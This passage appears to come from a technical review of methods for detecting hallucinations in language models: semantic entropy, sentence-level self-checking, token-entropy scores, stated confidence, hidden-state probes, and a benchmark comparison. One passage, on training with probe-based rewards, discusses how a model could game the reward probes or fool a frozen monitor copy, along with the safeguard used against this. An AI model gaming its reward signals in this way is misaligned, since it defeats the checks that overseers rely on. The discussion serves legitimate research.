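Semantic entropy can also flag a correct answer if the program splits one meaning into two clusters. Llama 2 correctly answered that BSkyB, a British broadcaster, launched its digital service on 1 October 1998. Some of its repeated answers gave the full date and others only the year. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program put them in separate clusters and flagged the question, even though the two answers agree for most purposes.

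The program can also make the opposite mistake and treat different answers as the same. When asked what encephalitis inflames, a model sometimes answered "brain" and other times "central nervous system". The program grouped these together, although the difference matters for this question. Farquhar and colleagues recommend checking real examples before using the method in a product, because the right level of detail depends on the subject.

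A question can also have many right answers. A model asked ten times to name a city in France could give ten different correct answers, which would have a semantic entropy of 2.30, the same as ten different invented answers. McCabe and colleagues built a set of 131 questions with up to 722 acceptable answers each to study such cases. Semantic entropy is best suited to questions with a single short answer.

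Karin Verspoor, a computer scientist at RMIT University in Australia, raised a different concern in a commentary in *Nature* about using one language model to answer the questions, another to group the answers and a third to grade them. According to Scimex's *Could AI help us detect when AI is lying?*, she wrote that this "does seem circular, and might be biased".

The concern has some basis. If the grouping model and the grader were both too strict about wording, the detector would tend to flag the same answers that the grader marked wrong, and it would look better than it is. But the team compared both models' judgments with those of people. The grouping model also only has to determine whether two answers agree, which is usually much easier than determining whether they are correct.

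### The cost, and the age of the tests

Farquhar and colleagues estimate that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating a single answer. Most of this goes into generating the additional answers, and the rest into comparing them. They suggest that about five answers are enough in practice. Each comparison takes little computation because the entailment model is small, and fewer comparisons are needed when most answers agree.

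The tenfold increase in computation is trivial for one question about a drug dose, but not for a service that answers millions of casual questions a day. Researchers have since trained probes that estimate semantic entropy from the model's hidden states for a single answer, which avoids most of the extra computation.

Llama 2, Falcon, Mistral 7B and the GPT-4 version that wrote the biographies all date from 2023, and the team acknowledged that newer models were already available when the paper came out. The tested models often gave varying answers to ordinary trivia questions, which current models mostly get right. The method should still work wherever a model's wrong answers vary, but 0.790 is not a good estimate of its AUROC on a model from 2026.

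Semantic entropy may now catch a smaller share of errors than it did in 2024, because the inconsistent errors it detects seem to be declining faster than consistent ones. Tan and colleagues counted errors on science questions in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models got larger, while consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. Those models are from 2024, and a larger model isn't the same as a newer one, but GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Humanity's First Exam suggest the same trend.

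## Other detectors based on repeated answers, probabilities and stated confidence

Semantic entropy requires about ten extra answers, depends on yes-or-no judgments of whether two answers mean the same thing, and usually gives a single score for a whole question. Researchers have tried to improve on each of these points. Some detectors still compare repeated answers, while others use the token probabilities of a single answer or the model's stated confidence.

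### Checking an answer sentence by sentence

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) introduced a detector that scores each sentence of a long answer separately. The program has the model write the passage 20 more times at a temperature of 1, then checks each original sentence against each new passage. In the most accurate version, a language model does this by answering yes or no to whether the new passage supports the sentence. A yes counts as 0 and a no as 1, and the sentence's score is the average. If 14 passages support a sentence and 6 don't, it scores 0.3.

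Other versions replace the yes-or-no question with methods that need less computation. One uses a small entailment model to estimate how likely each passage is to contradict the sentence. The simplest version counts how often each word appears across all the passages and scores the sentence by its rarest word, so an invented surname that appears only once stands out.

For the test, GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. The researchers labeled all 1,908 sentences and found errors in 73% of them. They scored detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly a detector's average precision over all levels of recall. Random guessing scores 73 for detecting false sentences and 27 for detecting true ones, the same as their percentages in the test.

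| Method | Finding false sentences | Finding true sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 73.0 | 27.0 |
| Average token probability | 83.2 | 54.0 |
| Rarest word | 85.6 | 58.5 |
| Entailment model | 92.5 | 66.1 |
| Yes-or-no question | 93.4 | 67.1 |

The yes-or-no version takes a lot of computation. The passages averaged eight sentences, so checking one means generating 20 more passages and asking about 160 questions. The entailment version did almost as well with a much smaller model. Using 4 extra passages instead of 20 lowered the correlation with human ratings of whole passages only from 0.78 to 0.76.

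Manakul and colleagues also replaced the extra passages with the opening paragraph of the person's real Wikipedia article, and the score for finding true sentences rose from 67 to 73. Part of that gain probably comes from catching errors that the model repeats across passages, which comparing the passages would miss. Another part may come from true details that the extra passages left out, since the yes-or-no version treats an omission like a contradiction.

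*SelfCheck-Eval* (Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues, 2026) updated the approach and compared three kinds of checker, based on word frequency, entailment and yes-or-no questions. When GPT-4o answered the yes-or-no questions, the score for finding true sentences in the same biographies rose to 75. The team then tested the checkers on mathematics. GPT-4o had attempted each of 998 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high school students, five times. The team labeled one solution per problem and found errors in 86% of them.

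They conclude that the checkers are good at detecting wrong solutions but poor at confirming right ones. Much of this contrast comes from the high share of wrong solutions. The word-frequency checker scored 87.2 for finding wrong solutions and 14.6 for finding right ones, barely better than the 86.3 and 13.7 expected from guessing. The yes-or-no checkers did better than chance. GPT-4o scored 94.9 and 30.6 when it reasoned first, and the older GPT-3.5 scored 95.3 and 57.6.

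Mathematics is difficult for these methods because two solutions can share nearly every step and still reach different answers, while two correct solutions can look quite different. Answers in this contest are whole numbers, so comparing only the final answers would avoid that problem, but it would not catch a wrong answer that the model repeats.

Changing a question can expose some errors that repeating it misses, as the results of Humanity's First Exam suggested. Pesaranghader and Li give the example of a model that reports a company's second-quarter profit as $3.7 billion for one wording of the question and $4.1 billion for another.

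### Measuring how similar two answers are

Semantic entropy either puts two answers in the same cluster or treats them as unrelated. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Kernel Language Entropy* that semantic entropy therefore separates "apple" from "granny smith" as strongly as from "house". Their method measures degrees of similarity instead.

An entailment model compares every pair of answers in both directions. Each direction adds 1 to the pair's similarity for entailment, 0.5 for a neutral judgment and 0 for a contradiction. The program then spreads similarity through the network of answers, so two answers that both resemble a third also count as somewhat alike. This produces a table of similarities, called a kernel, which the program scales so that its eigenvalues add up to 1. The eigenvalues, which describe how much of the table's content lies along each independent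 direction, replace the cluster probabilities in the entropy formula.

Suppose five answers say "1 October 1998" and five say "1998". Semantic entropy would put them in two equal clusters and give a score of 0.69. If the two groups have a similarity of s, on a scale from 0 to 1, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. At s = 0.8 they are 0.9 and 0.1, and the score falls to 0.33. At s = 0 the score is 0.69 again, because semantic entropy is a special case of the method.

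Nikitin and colleagues tested 12 models on five question sets. Average AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.79 for Llama 2 70B and from 0.75 to 0.79 for Falcon 40B, the two largest models.

A later comparison found a much smaller gain. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, tested four open-weight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on four question sets. The average AUROC was 0.800 for semantic entropy and 0.808 for Kernel Language Entropy. One possible reason for the smaller gain is that they did not test the elementary math problems, where Kernel Language Entropy had its largest gain for Llama 2 70B, of 14 points.

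Li and Du propose a further refinement, meant to make the grouping less sensitive to the order of the answers and to single wrong entailment judgments. In their method, each answer belongs partly to several groups. They also replace ordinary entropy with a version that gives rare meanings less weight:

order-2 Rényi entropy = −ln(p₁² + p₂² + …)

For the earlier split of six answers for Canberra, three for Sydney and one for Melbourne, the order-2 version of entropy is 0.78 and ordinary entropy is 0.90. If the Melbourne answer had been another Sydney, ordinary entropy would fall by 0.22 and the order-2 version by 0.12, so a single stray answer affects the order-2 version less.

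Their method had an average AUROC of 0.819, about two points above semantic entropy. On the smallest model, allowing partial membership in groups instead of strict groups added 1.5 points. The choice of entropy mattered about as much. With a setting close to ordinary entropy, the method scored 0.796 on that model, slightly below semantic entropy's 0.801. They compared six settings on the same question sets used for the main results, which probably raises the method's scores a little. A much simpler score, based on how strongly each answer is linked to the others, averaged 0.814, so most of the benefit seems to come simply from using degrees of similarity.

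### Using fewer answers

Sampling ten answers is unnecessary when the model can clearly answer the question. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) describes a program that samples one answer at a time. After each answer, it updates a range of plausible values for the semantic entropy, and it stops when the range is narrow enough.

The program also uses the probability of each answer's exact wording. A meaning is at least as probable as any one way of phrasing it. If the first answer is "Canberra" and that word alone has a probability of 95%, all other meanings together have at most 5%. If there is only one other meaning, the entropy is at most 0.20, so the program can stop after one answer. If the first answer has a probability of 30%, the program needs more answers.

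*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* tested three models on four question sets. With two answers per question, its estimate had an average AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.68 for the discrete version of semantic entropy. With five answers, the gap shrank to less than 0.02. When the number of answers was set automatically, the method matched the standard one with 59% as many answers on average, though the paper's journal abstract gives 53%. The method requires token probabilities and sample questions from which to learn how many meanings to expect.

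In *Efficient Hallucination Detection*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) combine a similar stopping rule with changes that steer the model toward meanings it has not yet produced. They report needing about half as many answers as existing methods when only a few can be generated.

Other work gets a better estimate from the same answers. *SENECA* (2026) estimates how much probability belongs to meanings that have not appeared, and was more accurate than earlier estimators on small samples from 72 test distributions. McCabe and colleagues found that when a very rare meaning happened to appear early, their similar correction greatly overestimated how many other rare meanings remained.

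Detection also gets worse with too few answers. On the smallest model, Li and Du's method had an average AUROC of 0.73 with three answers, 0.77 with five and 0.81 with ten. Using fifty answers gave almost no improvement over ten.

### The Calibrated Entropy Score

A program with access to token probabilities can look for uncertainty in the one answer the user receives. At each step, the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities measures how widely they are spread across the possible tokens. In the Australian example, the entropy at the city name is 0.90.

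The simplest detector averages these values over the answer, but the average can hide the token that matters. In "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the first five tokens might each have an entropy of 0.02. The average is then only 0.17, although the city name was close to a guess. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, therefore combine the average with the peak. Their Calibrated Entropy Score takes four steps:

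1. Collect a model's answers to some sample questions, and have a person or another model mark which are correct.
2. Pool the token entropies of all the correct answers. For any value z, F(z) is the share of them that are no higher than z.
3. Find the average and the highest token entropy of a new answer.
4. Compute the score: √(F(average) × F(highest)).

If 70% of the pooled entropies are at or below 0.17 and 90% are at or below 0.90, the Sydney answer scores √(0.7 × 0.9) = 0.79. As with semantic entropy, a developer has to choose a threshold.

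Villani and colleagues treat detection as a hypothesis test. The starting assumption, or null hypothesis, is that the new answer's token entropies come from the same distribution as those of correct answers. If the score is above the threshold, the program rejects this assumption and flags the answer.

They prove two kinds of guarantee. The first is that, with L correct sample answers, the chance that the reference curve F is off by more than ε anywhere is at most 2 × exp(−2Lε²). With 500 correct answers, the chance of an error larger than 10 percentage points is below 1 in 10,000.

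The second limits false alarms and missed errors, both of which become exponentially rarer as answers get longer. For false alarms, the bound is:

false-alarm rate ≤ exp(−2m × gap² / (ln d)²)

Here m is the number of tokens in the answer, d is the vocabulary size, and the gap is the average entropy used to set the threshold minus the average entropy of correct answers. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a 50-token answer and a gap of 0.5, the bound is 83%, which is almost no guarantee. For a 1,000-token answer, it falls to 3%. Calculating entropy from only the 20 most likely tokens lowers the 50-token bound to 6%, but a smaller gap would raise it.

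The second guarantee also assumes that the token entropies in an answer are independent, which Villani and colleagues acknowledge is not strictly true. For example, once a model has written the first half of an invented name, the second half may be nearly certain. No version of the guarantee covers an error that the model makes with the same token entropies as a correct answer, such as a misconception it learned from its training text. The test is also weak for answers shorter than about 10 tokens, which include many answers to factual questions.

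The experiments covered ten models, including Llama models and GPT-4.1, and eight question sets, with 500 answers for each combination. In 72 of the 80 combinations, correct and false answers had significantly different token entropies. But the differences were small. The largest gap between the two distributions was typically 10 percentage points.

The full results for two of the models give these average AUROCs over the eight question sets:

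| Detector | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated Entropy Score | 0.665 | 0.678 |
| Average token entropy | 0.660 | 0.674 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.637 | 0.578 |

The score did better than semantic entropy without requiring any extra answers, but it was only about half a point better than the plain average of token entropies. The researchers also built the reference curve from the same answers they used for testing. This probably matters little for the version in the table, which pools correct and incorrect answers without using the labels. But they also compared 44 ways of summarizing the entropies on this data, and the half-point gain could come partly from picking the best one.

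Token entropy can also make a correct answer look risky just because the model could phrase it in several ways. Semantic entropy was designed to fix this weakness.

The probabilities have to come from the model that wrote the answer. When Manakul and colleagues used a Llama model's probabilities to judge text written by GPT-3, the average token probability scored 75 at finding false sentences, which is barely better than guessing. The score was 83 with GPT-3's own probabilities.

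### Asking the model how sure it is

Detectors that use stated confidence don't need access to the model's probabilities. Pesaranghader and Li describe prompting the model a second time to rate, from 0 to 1, its confidence that its statement is correct. In their example, a model answers that the Bank of Canada intends to raise interest rates and gives a confidence of 0.65. The program treats this score as a warning and looks for evidence before showing the answer to a customer.

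A model generates its stated confidence like any other text, and how informative that number is depends on training, as the experiments with the Brier reward showed. A program also can't rely on models to express doubt unprompted, since current models gave no warning in most of their failed attempts on Humanity's First Exam.

P(True) is a related signal that doesn't require the model to state a number. It is the probability a model gives to the word "True" when asked about its own answer. Ciosek and colleagues found that its average AUROC was 0.45 for Llama 2 7B, 0.57 for Llama 3.2 3B, and 0.73 for Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from January 2025. On the Mistral model, their version of semantic entropy reached 0.77 with five answers. Self-assessment may be catching up as models improve, but three models from two companies are not enough to establish a trend.

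Entropy misses mistakes that a model makes confidently and repeatedly, so Pesaranghader and Li suggest using calibration error to deal with them. A developer can use calibration error to learn that a model's confidence on some subject is unreliable, but not to identify individual false answers, because even a well-calibrated model may give right and wrong answers the same confidence.

### What each method requires and misses

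The calls in this table are in addition to the answer being checked.

| Method | Access needed | Extra model calls | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, yes-or-no version | Text only | 20 passages, plus 20 questions per sentence | False claims that most of the passages repeat |
| Kernel Language Entropy, and Li and Du's method | Text only | 10 answers, plus 90 checks by a small entailment model | Consistent errors |
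| Semantic entropy with adaptive sampling | Text and token probabilities | Usually fewer than 10 answers, plus entailment checks | Consistent errors |
| Calibrated Entropy Score | Token probabilities | None | Errors with low token entropy, and errors in very short answers |
| Stated confidence | Text only | One, or none if the first prompt asks for a rating | Errors that the model rates as probably right |

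## Reading signs of error from a model's hidden states

A detector can use a model's internal calculations as well as its outputs, such as repeated answers, token probabilities and stated confidence. Each of the model's layers (successive stages of calculation) produces a hidden state for every token. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, and each hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers. If some pattern in these numbers tends to accompany wrong answers, a small classifier called a probe can learn to recognize it.

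### How to build a probe

The simplest version takes five steps:

1. Have the model answer a few thousand questions with known answers.
2. Label each answer right or wrong.
3. Save the hidden state at one layer and one token, often the last token of the answer.
4. Fit a logistic regression, a standard statistical method that finds the weights that best separate wrong answers from right ones.
5. Apply those weights to new answers as the model writes them.

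The probe's estimate of the probability that an answer is wrong is:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. To calculate w · h, each number is multiplied by its weight and the results are added up. The constant b is then added, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns the total into a probability, p. If a hidden state had only three numbers, 0.5, −1.2 and 2.0, with weights of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.8 and a constant of −1, the total would be 0.5 − 0.6 + 1.6 − 1 = 0.5, and p would be 0.62.

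The model computes its hidden states anyway, so a probe adds a few thousand multiplications to the billions needed for each token. The probe does require access to the model's internals, which Li and colleagues call white-box access. The developer and anyone who runs an open-weight model have this access, but a customer who uses a closed model over the internet does not.

The best layer for detecting errors varies between models, so researchers usually try several. The middle and later layers tend to work better than the last one, which mostly serves to choose the next token.

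### SAPLMA and true-or-false sentences

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) introduced SAPLMA, an influential early version of this method, in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They reasoned that a model needs some internal record of whether a sentence is true to predict what comes next. After "The sun orbits the Earth", for instance, a text is likely to say next that this is an old misconception.

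A model could have such a record and still write something false, because it generates one token at a time and cannot revise earlier ones. After "Pluto is the", a natural next word is "smallest", since Pluto used to be classified as the smallest planet. It is then hard to finish the sentence truthfully, and GPT-4 wrote "Pluto is the smallest dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false.

To test the idea, they collected 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They made most of the false ones by swapping in a value from another row of a table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". Their probe was a small neural network instead of a logistic regression. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it couldn't succeed by learning facts about the test topic.

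At the best of the five layers tested, the probe labeled 71% of sentences correctly with OPT-6.7B and 83% with Llama 2 7B, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy with Llama 2 ranged from 69% on sentences about chemical elements to 92% on those about cities. When OPT was shown a few solved examples and judged the sentences itself, it got only 54% right.

The results were weaker on 245 sentences that OPT had written itself, which is the case that matters for catching hallucinations. The probe on the best layer had an AUROC of 0.76 and an accuracy of 64%, or 71% after Azaria and Mitchell used some of these sentences to adjust the threshold. GPT-4, a stronger model that costs more to run than the probe, classified 84% of the sentences correctly from their text alone.

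### Predicting semantic entropy from one answer

In *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), Kossen, Han and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the model's semantic entropy on a question is high or low, instead of whether its answer is right.

For each training question, the program saves the hidden state from one low-temperature answer and computes the discrete semantic entropy of ten other answers. It then divides the questions into high- and low-entropy groups, using the cut-off that makes the entropy scores within each group as similar as possible. A logistic regression learns to predict the group from the hidden state.

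Training such a probe does not require knowing the right answers, because the labels depend only on how much the model's own answers differ. A developer could therefore use any suitable questions, including ones that no reference work covers.

Once trained, the probe needs only the answer the user receives. The model generates the ten extra answers only once for each training question, whereas semantic entropy requires them for every user question. A probe trained on 10,000 questions therefore saves computation overall after about 10,000 user questions. A version that reads the last token of the question works almost as well and can flag a question before the model writes anything.

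Across models and question sets, the probes distinguished high from low semantic entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95. Kossen and colleagues also checked that the probes responded to changes in the model's uncertainty. When they gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's scores fell too, although it had been trained only on questions without passages.

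These probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on right-or-wrong labels when the test questions came from the same collections as the training questions. On a collection left out of training, their AUROC was 2 to 10 points higher on average than that of the label-trained probes, depending on the model and the length of the answers. They performed worse than semantic entropy computed from ten answers and, like semantic entropy, cannot catch errors that a model makes consistently.

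### Flagging invented names and dates in long answers

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, score every token of a long answer to find false names, dates, citations and other entities. They target entities because each one occupies a definite stretch of text and a program can flag it as soon as it appears.

Models wrote long, detailed answers to questions on subjects such as biology, famous people and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities in the answers, searched the web for each one and labeled it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". Entities with either of the last two labels count as hallucinations.

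The probe reads a layer about 95% of the way through the model and gives each token a probability of error. An entity's score is the highest of its tokens' probabilities, since the error may be in just one of them. In "born in 2002", for example, only the last two digits might be wrong. Training gradually shifts its emphasis from labeling every token correctly to getting this highest score right.

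A more elaborate version also trains small additions to the model's own layers, known as LoRA adapters, that bring out the signal. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Test | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
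| MATH (math problems) | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The training data included no HealthBench or MATH questions. On the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the lead on long answers was similar, but token entropy beat the linear probe on trivia, 0.94 to 0.92. LoRA probes for three more models, from the Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on LongFact.

The comparison probably favors the probes somewhat, because Claude labeled both the training answers and the long test answers. A probe could learn some of Claude's mistakes and be scored as correct for repeating them. When Obeso and colleagues tested the labeling system by planting 904 errors in Wikipedia passages, it found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. Even so, label errors are unlikely to explain a 19-point gap on LongFact.

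The best probe caught 72% of false entities on LongFact and wrongly flagged 10% of true ones. At those rates, in an answer with 50 entities, 5 of them false, it would flag an average of 3.6 false entities and 4.5 true ones.

Probes trained only on trivia had AUROCs about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers. The loss was less than 0.05 when probes trained on long answers were tested on trivia. The method focuses on entities and was not designed for false claims that connect real entities incorrectly, such as the earlier claim that Marie Curie won the chemistry prize in 1903, although the labeling system sometimes marks a whole phrase in such cases.

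A probe can also detect errors in text that another model wrote. When Obeso and colleagues fed one model's answers to a second model and applied the second model's probe, AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses the same approach to check answers against documents. Its probes on four "observer" models had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.89, and an observer with 3 billion parameters did nearly as well as one almost five times larger. The user of a closed model could therefore check its answers with a probe on a small open-weight model, but would have to run that model too.

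### Using probes to change a model's answers

The simplest use of the probe is to stop an answer when a token's score passes a threshold and output "I don't know" instead. Obeso and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.3 70B on SimpleQA. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lower thresholds raised its accuracy on the questions it still answered, but a meaningful cut in hallucinations also removed about half of the correct answers. They consider that loss too large for a real product.

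Other methods change the hidden states directly. A 2023 technique by Kenneth Li and colleagues, cited in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026), makes answers more truthful by shifting some of a model's internal values as it writes. The 2026 paper instead uses internal signals as a reward during training.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) describe that kind of training in detail in *Features as Rewards*. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, and they trained Google's Gemma 3 12B. One probe marks the claims in a long answer, and another estimates the probability that each claim is false. When that estimate is high, the model reviews the claim in a separate exchange and keeps, retracts or corrects it. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning uses those scores as rewards, together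 with checks that the text is readable and on topic.

All four probes learned from labels that Gemini 2.5 Pro produced using web search. The probes then replaced Gemini as the grader during the language model's training. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. Having Gemini grade every attempt would have cost an estimated $344,000.

The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. That figure has three parts:

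- 10 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place.
- 35 points came from inserting the retractions and corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more careful.
- 13 points came from the corrected or retracted claims themselves.

Most of the gain therefore depends on running the probes every time the model answers. A developer who released the trained model without the probes would get only the 10%. The original model, before this training, also made roughly 30% fewer false claims when it ran with the probes and inserted its own corrections.

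Many errors still remained. Out of 100 false claims, the probes caught about 56. The model corrected about 12 of these, properly retracted 20 and mishandled 24. The trained model made an average of 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original, so its lower error rate didn't come from writing less. Its scores on most standard tests barely changed, though it lost 2 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

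If the probe read the hidden states of the model in training, the model could learn to earn rewards by changing those states while its claims stayed just as false. To prevent this, Prasad and colleagues had a frozen copy of the original model read each retraction or correction, and applied the reward probes to the copy's hidden states. The model in training could then influence its reward only through the text it wrote.

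That closes one loophole, but the model could still learn to write false sentences that get good scores from the frozen copy. After 360 training steps, Gemini, which did not give the rewards, found fewer errors, so the model had not learned mainly to fool the probes. However, Gemini had also labeled the probes' training data, so it might miss some of the same errors. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that longer training could change the result.

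Reinforcement learning can also make an existing probe out of date. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites work by Nabi (2026) in which a probe refitted after training was as accurate as before, but the pattern it relied on had shifted. In the paper's own experiments, however, a probe fitted before training and left unchanged still detected the internal signal, even in models that had come to give the same verdict every time. Developers who train a model further should therefore retest its probes, whether or not the probes were used in the training.

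### Does a model "know" when it is wrong?

Some later results seem to support the strong claim in the title of SAPLMA's paper. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00 for linear probes on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Hidden states also seem to contain information that models don't output when asked. When Prasad and colleagues used probes to pick the best of 256 attempted corrections, the choices were right nearly 15 percentage points more often than when they used Gemma's own ratings.

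Probes don't always have this advantage over a model's own judgment. Yang and colleagues tested a probe that predicts from the question alone whether a model can solve a math problem. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to solvable and unsolvable problems, the probe scored 0.70 and 0.71 for two Qwen models. After reinforcement learning trained them to make the prediction themselves, the same models scored 0.84 and 0.85.

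A probe can also score well on held-out questions from the same benchmark by using a shortcut, without detecting truth. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found such a shortcut in RAGTruth, a popular test of faithfulness to documents that mixes question answering, summaries and descriptions of structured data. Llama 2 7B made errors in 86% of the data descriptions but only about half of the other answers. A rule that flagged every data description and nothing else had an AUROC of 0.71, about the same as SAPLMA (0.70) and a semantic entropy probe (0.71).

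Dubanowska and colleagues then tested probes on material unlike their training data. A logistic regression that scored 0.80 on RAGTruth fell to 0.51, no better than guessing, on a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They also describe a study by Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) in which adding "not" to the test sentences reduced SAPLMA to chance. *Grounding Probes* at least avoids the RAGTruth shortcut by reporting each kind of task separately, and it still finds AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.88.

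Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, offer an explanation for some of these failures. They argue that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something it learned about the subject, which often goes along with being right but is not the same. Asked where the little-known Brenda Johnston was born, a model has nothing to recall and might guess Portland. Asked where Barack Obama was born, it might answer Chicago, a city its training text often mentions with him. (The paper's example of a correct answer, that Obama studied in Chicago, is itself false. He taught there.)

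To separate these two kinds of error, they had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 factual sentences. They then blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. If a wrong answer depended on the name more than the average right answer did, they classed it as "associated", like Chicago for Obama. They classed the rest as "unassociated". These are the AUROCs for Llama:

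| Detector | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |

Associated errors were only 16% of all errors, but they made up about 29% of errors on the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views, compared with about 1% on the least viewed. The probes therefore work worst on the well-known subjects people are most likely to ask about. Training Llama to decline was also less effective for associated errors. It learned to decline 82% of unassociated errors but, in a separate run, only 33% of associated ones.

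Part of this overlap follows from the definition, since Cheang and colleagues selected associated errors for resembling right answers in one respect. But measurements not used in the selection, such as the strength of the hidden states at the subject's name, showed the same resemblance. An AUROC of 0.69 means that some information about correctness remains, though too little to rely on.

The most direct response to the transfer failures came in November 2026 from Bhandari, M R and colleagues, in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*. They suspected that ordinary right-or-wrong labels teach probes to use shortcuts such as the length of an answer. They therefore added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was correct. Each word followed half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, so a probe that relied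 only on answer length would do no better than chance.

They trained small neural networks on TriviaQA alone, then tested them on two other sets of factual questions:

| Model | HaluEval, ordinary labels | HaluEval, balanced labels | PopQA, ordinary labels | PopQA, balanced labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

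With balanced labels, the probes scored higher in five of the six cases, and the average AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.67. All six scores were clearly above chance, so at least part of the signal carries over to new questions. The labels may not have caused the improvement, because the two kinds of probe also read different tokens. All three sets contain short factual questions, which makes this an easier test than moving from data descriptions to questions about passages.

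The signal also seems more complicated than a single "truth direction" in the hidden states. Bhandari and colleagues reduced each of Gemma's hidden states from 2,304 numbers to 64. The probe then kept 95% of its advantage over guessing on HaluEval but only 56% on PopQA, which asks about more obscure subjects.

These results contradict the claim that probes learn only shortcuts. They don't rule out Cheang and colleagues' explanation that probes detect recall rather than truth, because a recall signal would also transfer between sets of factual questions. The better transfer of semantic entropy probes fits this explanation too, since they are trained to detect uncertainty, without labels for whether an answer is true. A more decisive test would be to train a probe with balanced labels and try it only on associated errors, such as giving Chicago as Obama's birthplace.

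## How detectors compare under the same test conditions

Researchers usually test a new detector on their own choice of models and questions, so comparing AUROC across papers does not show which detector is better. OpenHalDet, a benchmark that Li and colleagues released in June 2026, removes many of these differences by running 16 detectors on the same answers, with the same labels, on 17 datasets.

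### Sixteen detectors on the same answers

Four open-weight models wrote the answers: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. GPT-4o mini compared each answer with reference answers and labeled it correct, a hallucination or an abstention. The benchmark leaves out the abstentions. Each model also wrote five more answers to every question at a temperature of 1, and all the detectors that compare repeated answers used the same five. The benchmark used 60% of each dataset to train the detectors that need training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.

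On question answering, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.59 to 0.66, depending on the model. SAPLMA, the probe that reads hidden states, scored 0.74 to 0.81. The table gives averages over the four models for these two detectors and three others. Perplexity measures how improbable an answer's tokens were on average. In self-evaluation, the model judges its own answer, much like P(True). MIND is another probe.

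| Task | Semantic entropy | Perplexity | Self-evaluation | SAPLMA | MIND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (8 datasets) | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Summaries | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Elementary math | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Science problems | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
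| Programming | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Calls to software tools | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Multilingual reading | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

The two probes did best on most tasks and led by a wide margin on tool calls. None of the five detectors was much use on summaries. Perplexity, which needs only the token probabilities of the answer itself, matched or beat semantic entropy on every task.

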